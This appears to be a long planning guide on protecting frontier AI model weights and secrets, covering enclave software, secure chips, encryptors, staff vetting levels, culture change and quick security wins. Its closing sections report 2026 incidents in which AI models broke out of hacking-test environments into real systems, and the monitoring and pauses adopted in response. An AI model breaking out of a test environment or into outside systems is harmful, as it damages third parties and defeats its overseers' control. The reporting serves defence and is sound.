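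This work can start long before there is a building, and the benchmarks by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest an order for it. At ISL3, a developer audits outside code and freezes the versions it uses. ISL4 adds a continuously updated inventory of software components and a build process that always produces the same program from the same source, and it rules out AI coding assistants that run elsewhere. At ISL5, the developer needs formally verified systems software, which is mathematically proven to do what its specification requires. Freezing versions is ordinary engineering that a team can begin this week on its current network, and without it nobody can say exactly which code they are approving.

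One part of the plan depends on unfinished research. All outside data must pass through a physically separate staging area, where automatic tools look for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. The task force admits that the best available tools can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. Because no one can predict when research will solve this problem, the developer should plan to build the staging area and train human reviewers without making the schedule depend on perfect detection.

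### Training spread over several sites

The enclave rules create a problem for companies that want to train one model in several places. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and the developer may not connect two enclaves by network. Anything above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media such as disks.

During training, the machines repeatedly share corrections to the model, called gradients. A full set has roughly one number per weight, so for the one-terabyte model it could take up about a terabyte. Sending that at 32 kilobytes a second would take a year. A courier could deliver it on disks in a day, but ordinary training may share corrections every few seconds.

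The task force suggests one speculative way around this. Each site would train the model separately through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and couriers would carry corrections between sites once a day. Nobody has shown that this would work at full scale, and the task force thinks training across several sites may be infeasible under its rules. It might relax those rules if someone showed that encrypted long-distance links are safe from a leading state.

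If the rules stay as they are, a protected training run must fit in one facility, so the site needs enough power and space for the largest run the developer expects. A company that buys three medium-sized sites this year may find in 2028 that none of them can hold the run it wants to protect. Before signing for the land, the developer should train a small model on two groups of machines that exchange corrections only once a day, and measure how much performance suffers. This test requires only some researchers and spare computing power.

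### Chips: agree the features before manufacture

An ordinary server processor, called the host, controls the AI chips, or accelerators. An attacker who takes over the host can usually reach the accelerator's memory, which holds the weights. The task force wants accelerators that protect the data in their memory even when the host is compromised. Such an accelerator would receive encrypted data, block the host from part of its own memory, and decrypt the data there. It would restore the host's access only after doing the calculation and encrypting the result.

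To do this, the chip needs a protected store for its encryption keys and a built-in identity that it can prove to other machines. It must block unsigned code, encrypt its traffic with neighbouring chips, and resist or detect physical tampering. Most of these features depend on circuits that the manufacturer can't add after tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that fixing a security gap takes only meetings at the design stage, but once the silicon exists, the fix is expensive if it is possible at all. The vendor's tapeout is therefore a deadline that the developer doesn't set, and a developer that misses it has to wait for the next generation of chips.

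Existing chips have some of these protections. In March 2026 the task force found that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators relied on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory and check code, which falls short of a chip that does both itself. It also found that the threat models of commercial chips excluded physical attacks. Blackwell is no longer NVIDIA's newest generation, so a buyer should ask the vendor about both points for the exact product it plans to order. It should then test a sample on delivery to check that the host can't read isolated memory, that the chip can prove its identity and that it rejects unsigned firmware.

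A single developer may have little influence over a chip company, but a shared list of requirements could help. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, published one called S.O.L.I.D. in January 2026. It includes firmware signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, encrypted system memory and a dedicated security component that resists physical interference. The article about the list promotes a testing service, so it may be too optimistic about adoption. The requirements it describes don't include memory isolation controlled by the accelerator or encryption between chips, so a developer aiming for SL5 would have to add those to its contract.

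Software can also provide a partial substitute. An AI model normally runs as many small programs, called kernels, which the host launches one after another. Even if every kernel is approved and signed, an attacker who controls the host might run them in an unusual order that gradually copies out the weights. Engineers can prevent this by combining the kernels into a few larger programs, called fused kernels, and verifying that these don't leak data individually or in any combination.

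Fused kernels don't require the vendor's cooperation, so a developer can start on them at once. But engineers have to verify the kernels again whenever researchers change the model in a way that affects them, and the task force doesn't yet know whether the approach is practical for training or for studying a model's internal workings. Fused kernels also can't protect against someone who opens the server and attaches a probe. A developer would be wise to work on fused kernels for running finished models, where the code changes less often, while it negotiates with vendors about a later chip.

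### Encryptors and the cables between buildings

If the isolated network covers more than one site, inline network encryptors must encrypt all traffic between the sites. The Standard requires at least two in series on each connection, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Each end of a connection needs a matching pair, so linking two sites takes four devices and linking three sites directly to one another takes 12. Developers also need spares, because an encryptor that fails safely cuts the connection.

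Each device must contain a cryptographic module validated to Level 3 or higher of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for such modules. An approved laboratory tests the module and government reviewers then check the results, so a manufacturer with a new product may face a wait that the developer can't shorten. A developer can avoid that wait by choosing products that already have a certificate. It should also ask both manufacturers for a delivery date in writing, because the link can't be completed until both products arrive.

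Companies working for the government may be able to use encryptors that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard. The task force has not decided whether the ordinary certificate is good enough against the strongest states. This uncertainty is a reason to ask early about government cooperation, but not to delay ordering equipment for the first site, which may not need a long-distance link.

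Cabling can require construction work. Traffic that leaves a weight enclave's protected room must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even if it is encrypted. The ordinary rules for ICD 705 facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic. A developer that puts its enclave and research offices in separate buildings should therefore include the conduit in its building plans before construction starts.

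### Is the physical protection worth it?

Experts disagree about how much physical protection is necessary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists about measures such as soundproofing, shielded rooms and defences against leaking signals. Some with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its cost, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought it essential against a hostile state.

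The researchers don't report how many people took each side. They held a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom contributed remotely, and conducted eight interviews. Only one workshop participant had expertise in radio attacks, while three specialised in hardware security and three in spying through human contacts. Experienced people therefore disagree, but a developer can't tell from this study which view most experts hold.

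A spy may be able to steal an algorithmic secret by overhearing a conversation or reading a screen through a window, but a terabyte of weights is too much data to steal that way. Soundproof walls are therefore much more useful in rooms where researchers discuss their methods than in server halls. Radio shielding is easier to justify than soundproofing in a server hall, because leaking signals could reveal the encryption keys that protect the weights.

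Intelligence veterans may know of attacks that remain classified, which would explain their confidence, but they have also spent their careers in organisations that give up a lot for secrecy. Cybersecurity specialists mostly see attacks that arrive over a network, and may have had little chance to find others. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attacks on its emissions, and says its secret designs make it hard for independent researchers to study. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. The IAPS assessment doesn't fully settle the matter either, because Asher Brass-Gershovich, who co-wrote it with one other person, also led the RAND study.

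A developer unsure which attacker it faces can still set priorities by considering which attacks each measure would stop. Attackers of every class can try to break in over a network, so isolating the weights and limiting the outbound line help whether or not a state ever sends anyone to the site. Requests to chip vendors are also useful in either case, because a chip that protects its own memory helps against a remote attacker who has taken over the host. These measures should come first. Measures against leaking signals matter mainly if a capable state is willing to put people or equipment near the building, or to tamper with what goes into it.

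The developer can then sort the doubtful measures by how hard they would be to add later. A windowless room with continuous walls, a conduit route and enough space for heavier racks are difficult to add to a finished building. For the 10,000-square-foot room, the published costs differ by up to $6.5 million. Even if stricter protection accounted for the whole difference, a large developer might rather pay it than wait six months or more for a replacement room after the threat becomes clear. Shielded racks are easier to postpone, provided the developer has checked that they will fit and that the cooling will still work. The case for postponing them is stronger because the task force may lower the requirement.

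Government practice supports a selective approach. The officials whom Dahms and Cartagena describe decide which additional protections are worth their cost at each site, rather than applying the maximum everywhere. An AI developer could hire people with intelligence experience to make that assessment and ask its own cybersecurity staff to challenge it. It should do this during the specification, when decisions are still easy to change.

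The table puts the main items in this order of dependence. None of the durations is a measured average.

| Item | Documented duration | What it waits for | What waits for it | Cheapest early step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ICD 705 room | Rarely under 6 months in total (estimate, Adamo Security); 4–6 months at best, before accreditation (estimate, Bryan Construction) | Choice of attacker, site, permits | Shielded racks and storage of weights | Fill in ODNI's checklist for each candidate site |
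| Large hardened facility | Years (estimate, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | A site with power for the largest protected run | Secure training | Test whether training can be split between sites |
| Conduit between buildings | No figure in the Standard | Site layout | Enclave traffic between buildings | Draw the route before groundwork starts |
| Enclave software | No figure in the Standard | A list of all code that touches the weights | Moving research into the enclave | Freeze the versions of outside code |
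| Self-protecting AI chips | Years (estimate, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*) | The vendor's next open design | Protection of weights if the host is compromised | Ask vendors for their tapeout dates |
| Paired network encryptors | No figure in the Standard | Number of sites; two validated products | Links between sites | Get delivery dates for products already certified |
| Shielded racks | No figure in the Standard | Room layout, chip cooling and a settled shielding level | Installing chips that process protected weights | Reserve floor space and request quotes |

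## Start vetting and changing working habits

A hardened room is of little use until the developer has people it trusts to work in it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list personnel security programmes among the slow measures that a developer should plan now if it might eventually need ISL4 or ISL5. Experts in their study also rated spying through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, so this work is worth doing even if no state targets the developer.

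### What has to exist before the first clearance

A developer needs a whole programme before it can vet even one employee properly, so vetting takes longer than the few weeks that a questionnaire, a check of the answers and a manager's decision might suggest. The developer first has to classify its jobs by the access they involve, because that determines how deep each check must go. Lawyers then work out which questions and what kinds of monitoring the law allows. The security team has to wait for both steps before it can finish the questionnaire and the decision rules, such as what kind of foreign business tie would disqualify someone.

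The developer also has to hire investigators and people to decide their cases. Monitoring must be running before anyone gets access, since a background check covers only the past. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for security, legal and human resources staff to run this work as a single programme. One reason is that some insiders show warning signs at work, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues, before they do anything suspicious on a computer.

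The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021), a British government guide for companies, also includes investigations and discipline. Most of the people an AI developer vets first will already work there, so someone with access to model weights may fail the check. The developer should decide in advance whether to move that person to another job and who would hear an appeal.

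### The five sensitivity levels

The Standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and has the developer review each assignment every year. Employees at every level complete what the task force calls a Private SF-86. The original SF-86 is the US government's long questionnaire for national security jobs, and the private version relies on sources that a company can lawfully consult. Each level adds requirements to those of the level before it.

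| Level | Background check | Monitoring | Duties | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Private SF-86 and baseline checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Deeper than SenL-1 | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | More intensive | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs | Between 18 and 13 months |
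| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and references | More intensive | Give notice of travel; acknowledge two-person rules | Between 18 and 13 months |
| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | As SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Follow special custodian procedures; accept restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

Sensitive operations on weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The developer can enforce this by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorised people must also be present in a hardened room at all times. Anyone below SenL-5, including a SenL-4 employee or a vendor's technician, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit.

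These rules set a minimum size for the first group. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. A dozen people would be a sensible minimum. Four could probably staff a room that opens only in office hours.

Vetting is also ongoing, because people must be rescreened. Suppose a developer employs four investigators who can each finish five cases a month, and that rescreening takes as long as the first check. They could vet 120 custodians in six months. After that, about nine of the 120 would need rescreening each month, which would take nearly half of the team's time, and the team would also have to vet every new hire. Even if nobody left, the team could keep only 260 people up to date.

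The draft is unclear about how many people need the highest level, and the answer could change the whole schedule. It describes SenL-5 as a level for custodians of weights. But everyone on the isolated network has to work from a hardened room, so the draft, read literally, requires every researcher there to have SenL-5 or a permanent escort. The four investigators would need more than four years to vet 1,000 researchers, and they would fall behind on rescreening long before they finished. A developer should settle this before it hires investigators. It could, for example, keep SenL-5 for rooms that contain enclaves and write a separate rule for research offices, although that would depart from the current draft.

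### How long government clearances take

The task force doesn't say how long its own levels take, so US government clearances are the best available comparison. For company employees in the last quarter of 2025, ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports 227 days for Top Secret and 156 days for Secret. Both figures cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, so a developer that depends on one particular expert may have to wait longer.

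The investigation is only part of the wait. The government's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* puts the average Top Secret investigation at 57 days by the end of March 2026, for the fastest 90 per cent of cases. According to ClearanceJobs' *Customer Experience Takes Central Stage in Security Clearance Reform* (2026), the same report gives 220 days for the whole process for a high-risk position. The categories don't match exactly, and some of the high-risk cases began when investigations were slower. Still, the gap suggests that much of the time goes on other steps, such as deciding the case, which had become slower in late 2025. A developer could create the same bottleneck by hiring plenty of investigators but sending every decision to one busy security chief.

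Backlogs also affect how long vetting takes. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, shortened its Top Secret investigations by 50 days, or 32 per cent, in the last quarter of 2025, according to the *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. The agency's stock of cases had fallen by 56 per cent since January of that year. A private programme starts with no backlog, so it could plausibly vet at least its first group faster than the government would.

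All these figures are rough. GAO found in December 2025 that more than 60 per cent of the clearance data it reviewed was unreliable. Official goals are an even worse basis for planning, because agencies have missed them at nearly every stage. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites GAO's finding that Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114.

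An AI company can't simply send its staff through this system. The official definition, which RAND quotes, limits vetting to "people working for or on behalf of the government", which excludes an engineer training a commercial model. A classified contract would allow some staff to be vetted, but normally only US citizens whose work on the contract requires access. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) lets accredited companies sponsor their own employees for national security vetting, but the policy is for government contractors.

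Thiergart considers US clearance processes too slow for the AI industry and wants a new system that reuses what the government already has.

### Can a company vet well enough on its own?

The task force calls its five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. It leaves open whether they are strong enough for SL5.

The main reason to doubt a company's vetting is that the company can confirm a degree, search court records and telephone referees, but can't search intelligence files to learn that one of those referees works for a foreign service. A capable state could also send a candidate with a clean record, or wait until an employee has passed vetting and then threaten a relative abroad.

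State law restricts companies further. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security, examines the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act in California, where most leading developers have their headquarters. An employer that commissions an investigative report from an outside firm must describe the inquiry to the candidate, get written permission and allow the candidate to request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". The task force also hasn't resolved whether its monitoring is feasible under California's privacy law or under the Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans. Because employers can misuse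 private information, these protections are justified, and developers need to work out early how to comply with them.

But government vetting doesn't stop every insider either. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance. A company can also limit the damage any one person can do, which makes the quality of its vetting matter less.

A developer can reduce the risk of insider theft by requiring two people for every copy of the weights and by giving fewer people access. Suppose vetting leaves a 1 per cent chance that any given employee is secretly working for a foreign state, and that these chances are independent. If 100 people can each copy the weights alone, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is an agent. If every copy needs two people, a theft needs at least two agents, and the chance that the group contains them is 26 per cent. With only 20 people in the group, it falls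 to 1.7 per cent. The agents would also have to be on duty together, so the developer should rotate the pairs. The chances aren't actually independent, because a state that has recruited one employee may use that person to find another. But cutting the group from 100 to 20 probably does more good than any improvement a company could make to its vetting questionnaire.

Private vetting is therefore worth starting, but it's unlikely to be enough by itself against a top-priority operation by a leading state.

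The dispute is sharper because many AI researchers come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, in July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so it is not the share of foreign nationals. In another count, 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had taken their first degree in China. No company publishes its own figures. A citizens-only rule would still exclude many of the people who build the models, and Thiergart argues that there is no time to replace them.

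Just Security recommends looking at a person's contacts and conduct instead of nationality alone. US arms-export rules already take this approach for some transfers, with screening that covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials or citizens, and business ties. This seems fairer and probably more accurate, but it takes longer than checking a passport. If a researcher visits her parents in China every year, for example, a qualified reviewer would need to consider carefully whether this is ordinary family contact or a source of pressure on her. The task force has not yet decided what screening would be equivalent for non-US citizens and foreign offices.

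Governments can also restrict access by nationality without warning. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Where a licence is still required, each application covers one person, who can't do the controlled work until the government decides. A developer should know in advance which jobs such a rule would affect and who could cover them.

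A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways federal agencies may support AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation, which might reduce the conflict with California's law. Nevo proposes that two federal agencies, DCSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, develop screening for AI staff. He thinks this may require exceptions to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent.

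A developer should ask for this help now but shouldn't make its schedule depend on getting it. The government's computer system for vetting was begun in 2016 and due in 2019, but it may not be complete until 2027 or fiscal year 2028, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

### Changing habits on a schedule

Someone who has passed every vetting check can still paste a training recipe into an unapproved tool the night before a deadline. Preventing such lapses takes a set of tasks that a planner can assign durations to, but managers often treat it as a matter of attitude and leave it out of the plan.

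Leaders' incentives come first because staff will judge the rules by who gets promoted. If a team leader ignores the rules to ship a model on time and then gets a bonus, staff won't take the next security memo seriously. The developer can add security to its promotion criteria in a week, but employees won't see whether it applies them until the next round of promotions, which may be six or twelve months away. Executives also have to follow the same rules, including leaving their phones outside.

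A pilot group doesn't need clearances, so it can try the new way of working while vetting is still being set up. About 15 researchers could spend a month on a normal project in a mock environment, with no protected weights and no outside connection, and log every time a rule stopped them. The group should include some sceptics, because volunteers who already like security will put up with tools that their colleagues would abandon.

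Engineers then fix the problems the pilot found. If researchers have to wait three days for a software library to be approved, they will look for a way around the process, and faster approval will help more than another training course. Some problems will remain, so the developer also needs a way to grant exceptions. Each exception should have a named owner, a reason and an end date, after which access stops automatically unless someone justifies it again. Without an end date, an exception made during a busy week can become normal practice.

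The developer should run the second pilot during a real deadline, such as the last weeks before a model release. People who keep up the habits in a quiet month may drop them under that pressure, and the developer can't find out by asking them how they would behave.

If preparation takes two months, each pilot one month and the repairs three, the whole sequence takes seven months. A developer that starts on 1 November 2026 would finish on 1 June 2027. In the earlier example it had to be ready by 1 September 2027, which leaves three months of float. It may need some of that time to wait for a suitable deadline. Teams would then move to the new rules one after another during the six months of activation.

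Seven months is enough time to rehearse, but not to change a whole organisation. Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features in January 2002, and the company made its secure development process mandatory in 2004. Google began moving employees off its trusted internal network in 2011, and its engineers were still publishing papers about the migration in 2017. Time alone doesn't produce a shared culture. DCSA was created in 2019, but in February 2026 its acting director told Congress that it had never "forged a unified culture", according to IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo*.

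### What can go faster

The developer can save the most time by starting with a small group. Suppose the developer needs five months to set up the full programme, and vetting then takes as long as a Top Secret clearance for a company employee. If it started on 1 November 2026, it would have its first custodians on 14 November 2027, more than ten weeks late. If it first wrote the rules for SenL-5 alone, and this took two months, it would have those custodians on 16 August, about two weeks early. A group of twelve is also small enough for senior staff to interview each person properly.

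Just Security argues that most employees need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists, which would save more time. The Standard calls for everyone at the company to complete the long questionnaire. The lighter approach makes sense at the start, when time spent on a receptionist's file delays a custodian's. A developer aiming for SL5 could add the remaining questionnaires later.

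Provisional access lets people begin work before their vetting is complete. The Standard permits it with extra controls, which might include a constant escort, no vote in two-person approvals, and daily review of the person's activity. A provisional custodian can then learn the job and test the procedures without being able to move weights.

Provisional access risks becoming permanent. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for up to six months so that White House staff could start work. Homeland Security Newswire describes one aide who may have received it. According to MS Now, she repeatedly declined to begin the normal clearance process and worked there for more than a year without completing it. She has since received a clearance. An AI developer can avoid this by granting provisional access only after the person has submitted the questionnaire, and by setting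 it to expire automatically on a fixed date.

A record of how someone behaves takes time to build, even with extra money. A colleague who has reported her own mistakes for two years has given evidence that she can be trusted which an interview can't provide. Monitoring also improves with time, because the security team has to learn what a custodian's ordinary week looks like before it can recognise an unusual one. A developer that expects to need SL5 in 2028 should therefore choose likely custodians now and give them increasing responsibility, starting with less valuable models.

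### Signs that it isn't working

Exceptions to the rules give the earliest warning and are easy to count. If the developer grants 30 a month and each lasts three months, the number in force should level off at about 90. If it keeps climbing past that, either managers are renewing old exceptions or more teams are finding the rules unworkable. A rise in the first few weeks may just mean people have started asking permission for things they used to do without it.

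Unofficial tools are a worse sign because they show that people have stopped asking for permission. Investigators might find research notes in a private chat group, or traffic to an outside coding assistant. Punishing the first person they catch would teach everyone else to hide their use of such tools better. The developer should close the leak at once, find out what the tool did that the approved one couldn't, and discipline only people who carry on after they have a workable alternative.

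Departures take the longest to show up and are the hardest to repair. If three of 12 custodians resign, the remaining nine can barely keep two people in the room around the clock, and each replacement may need seven months of vetting. The developer should ask everyone who leaves or turns down a sensitive post whether the security rules contributed to the decision, and keep a few more people in vetting than it needs today.

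## Carry out the quick wins while the slow work runs

A developer that starts work on a hardened room and a vetting programme today will keep using its existing offices and network for a year or more. A thief could strike at any point during that time. Quick wins make theft harder, using people and equipment the company already has.

Quick wins also fix the weaknesses that the widest range of attackers can use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how feasible each method of theft was for each class of attacker. The experts judged several methods feasible even for a lone amateur, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking employees, getting secrets through former employees and planting malicious code in open-source software. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Leading states can use them too, so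 the weaknesses are worth fixing whichever attacker the developer fears.

### Sorting the measures by how soon they work

Most of RAND's measures for ISL1 and ISL2, the two lowest levels for protecting algorithmic secrets, are quick wins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "security hygiene" and think most organisations could adopt them quickly. They don't say how long each one takes, so the grouping below is a rough estimate for a large developer. The right-hand column adds measures from outside those two lists, mainly to protect weights.

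| Time to effect | From RAND's additions at ISL1 and ISL2 | Other fast measures |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Turn off macros (small programs inside documents); remove access keys from code that runs on customers' machines; ban insecure channels for secrets | Remove unused access; cancel exposed credentials |
| Weeks | Encrypt disks; allow only approved browser extensions; block lookups of known malicious sites; set up leaver procedures; share sensitive research only with teams that need it | Hardware login keys; fewer copies of the weights |
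| Months | Manage all laptops and phones centrally; grant access by role; detect intruders on devices and networks; train all staff | Outbound traffic limits; two-person approval; approved-software lists |

Some of the jobs in the first row take several steps. If a password for the training cluster turns up in an old code file, deleting the file isn't enough, because someone may already have copied the password. An engineer has to issue a new password, switch every program that uses the old one, cancel the old one, and then search the logs for anyone unfamiliar who used it. Cancelling the old password before switching the programs could stop a training run. Removing unused access is simpler. An administrator can list every account able to read the weights and remove access from those that haven't used it in 90 days, since anyone who still needs access can ask for it back.

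A procedure for departing staff is mostly a checklist, but its author has to find accounts HR doesn't know about, such as a login at an outside data supplier. The developer also needs to check what its own AI tools can access. A coding assistant that can search every project may show researchers secrets from projects they aren't allowed to see. The developer can prevent this by limiting the assistant to files its current user may open.

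Hardware login keys take weeks to roll out because every employee needs one, plus a spare. The key is a small device that the employee plugs in or taps to log in. If a company texts login codes instead, a thief with a convincing copy of the login page can collect a code and use it immediately. A hardware key ties its response to the address of the site requesting it, so a response given to the fake page doesn't work on the real one, even if the employee is fooled.

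The keys don't help if malware takes over a laptop after its owner has logged in, or if a caller persuades the help desk to register a new key. A developer should therefore tighten the help desk's rules and switch off the older login methods at the same time.

There is little public evidence on how much these measures reduce theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls to protect the weights of its more dangerous models. They include hardware keys and lists of approved software, which stop a laptop from running anything else. Anthropic says industry experience has shown such lists to be particularly effective, but it gives no before-and-after figures for any of its controls. The case for hardware keys here therefore rests on how they work. A developer can collect its own evidence by having testers send staff realistic phishing messages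 before and after it introduces the keys, and counting how many accounts the testers get into.

Two-person approval takes longer to set up because it affects every tool that reads the weights. Under Anthropic's system, an employee who wants access logs in with a hardware key and gives a reason, and a second person approves the request. The permission then expires automatically. This is fairly easy to set up for a researcher at a desk, but harder for a program that loads the weights overnight, when nobody is awake to approve it. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which automatic jobs may run and who approves changes to them.

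### Where ISL3 stops being quick

Measures for ISL1 and ISL2 mostly change settings and procedures that a company already has, but many ISL3 measures depend on one another. For example, ISL3 includes file labels that computers use to restrict what people can do with each file. Before the labels can work, someone has to define the sensitivity levels, staff have to label existing documents, and engineers have to check that the restrictions don't break researchers' programs.

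Compartmentalization changes in the same way. At ISL2, the head of a project can stop sending a sensitive design to people who don't need it. At ISL3, the company documents each compartment, lists its members, has them sign a separate confidentiality agreement, enforces the list through the login system and monitors what passes between compartments. That probably takes a large company many months. Researchers will also notice these controls every day, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the tension between security and productivity to grow at this level.

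They also think leading developers can probably begin on ISL3 today, though it is still slow work because it is much easier to begin than to finish. A few ISL3 measures are quick, such as banning removable drives, clearing desks and stopping outsiders from seeing in through the windows. A developer should do these now and put the labels and compartments in the slow schedule.

Completeness matters more than ambition at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider avoiding blind spots the most important concern at ISL2. If a company encrypts 95 per cent of its 2,000 laptops, a thief can still read the data on any of the other 100, and the company may not know which ones they are.

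### Limiting outbound traffic

A weight enclave will eventually have a very low limit, enforced in hardware, on how fast data can leave. A developer can impose a looser limit on its current network within months. At 10 megabits a second, a thief using the whole allowance would need about 9 days to copy one terabyte. At 1 megabit a second, the same theft would take about 93 days.

The table compares this with a compressed copy of the weights and with a training recipe of 50,000 lines, which would be about 2 megabytes. The last row shows the limit of 32 kilobytes a second from the enclave example.

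| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte of weights | 250-gigabyte compressed copy | 2-megabyte training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 6 hours | Under a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 2 days | 2 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days | 16 seconds |
| 0.256 megabits a second | 1 year | 3 months | 1 minute |

A limit only slows a theft, so its value depends on how quickly someone notices. If the security team reviews unusual traffic once a week, 9 days is barely enough. If it can cut the connection within half an hour after copying starts, a thief on a 10-megabit line gets about 2 gigabytes, or 0.2 per cent of the file. A patient thief can make detection harder by blending in with legitimate traffic. If that traffic normally uses 8 of the 10 megabits, the thief can use the other 2 and finish in about 46 days without exceeding the limit.

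Engineers also have to apply the limit to the whole cluster. If they instead allow each machine 10 megabits a second, a thief who controls 100 machines can send a different piece of the file from each one and finish in a little over two hours.

Backups, logs and large transfers between systems are usually the obstacle to a tighter limit, because they take up far more bandwidth than customers' text. A 10-megabit line can carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second. A company that has grown quickly may not know what all its large transfers are. Its engineers have to record what leaves the cluster, find an owner for each flow, and move or shrink the large ones before they lower the limit in steps. The measure takes months because of this preparation, though the final change may take an afternoon.

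Anthropic had "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It didn't publish the rates, but it expected them to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed, which implies that they weren't yet that low. Anthropic reported that setting the limits forced it to understand how data left its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving weights to a network with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

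After releasing its previous model, Anthropic decided to start preparing the protections before it was sure it needed them, so that it could practise and improve them. Some of the ideas were older, such as two-person control, which it had described publicly in July 2023. A developer starting from nothing shouldn't assume it could introduce 100 controls between one model and the next.

Outbound limits do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, as the last column of the table shows. RAND pointed out in 2024 that an engineer could carry a model's architecture out in their head. The limits also don't stop someone who removes a disk, or an intruder who sabotages a model without copying it. Anthropic designed ASL-3 as a whole for attackers below the level of a targeted state operation, and also excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights.

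### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in a hurry

Both companies made rapid changes in 2026 that show roughly what a developer can do within weeks. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could resume.

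Over the following weeks, OpenAI began to separate untrusted programs from one another and from the internet, so that breaking into one wouldn't be enough to get out. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. In August, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights.

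OpenAI mainly lost research time by doing this. For two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of what its models do, and estimates that this uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. This extra computing continues after the emergency is over.

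On 18 August, weeks after the incident, many workloads were still waiting for engineers to move them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which seems sensible because a developer that pauses everything equally also stops the work it could use to judge when it is safe to resume.

Anthropic's largest effort began earlier and had a different cause. In early April 2026, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. A new model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the company was using so many AI agents that its usual access controls no longer worked well. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product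 teams stopped developing most new features.

Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. By then, Anthropic had reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights or customer data. It had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. The default block is stricter than the preliminary limits of 2025 because engineers now have to justify each outbound connection.

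Anthropic had hardened its own systems, but admitted that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had entered real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. An outside partner's test environment, which should have been sealed, was open to the internet. Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. During the pause, it built an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. It also asked its partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed.

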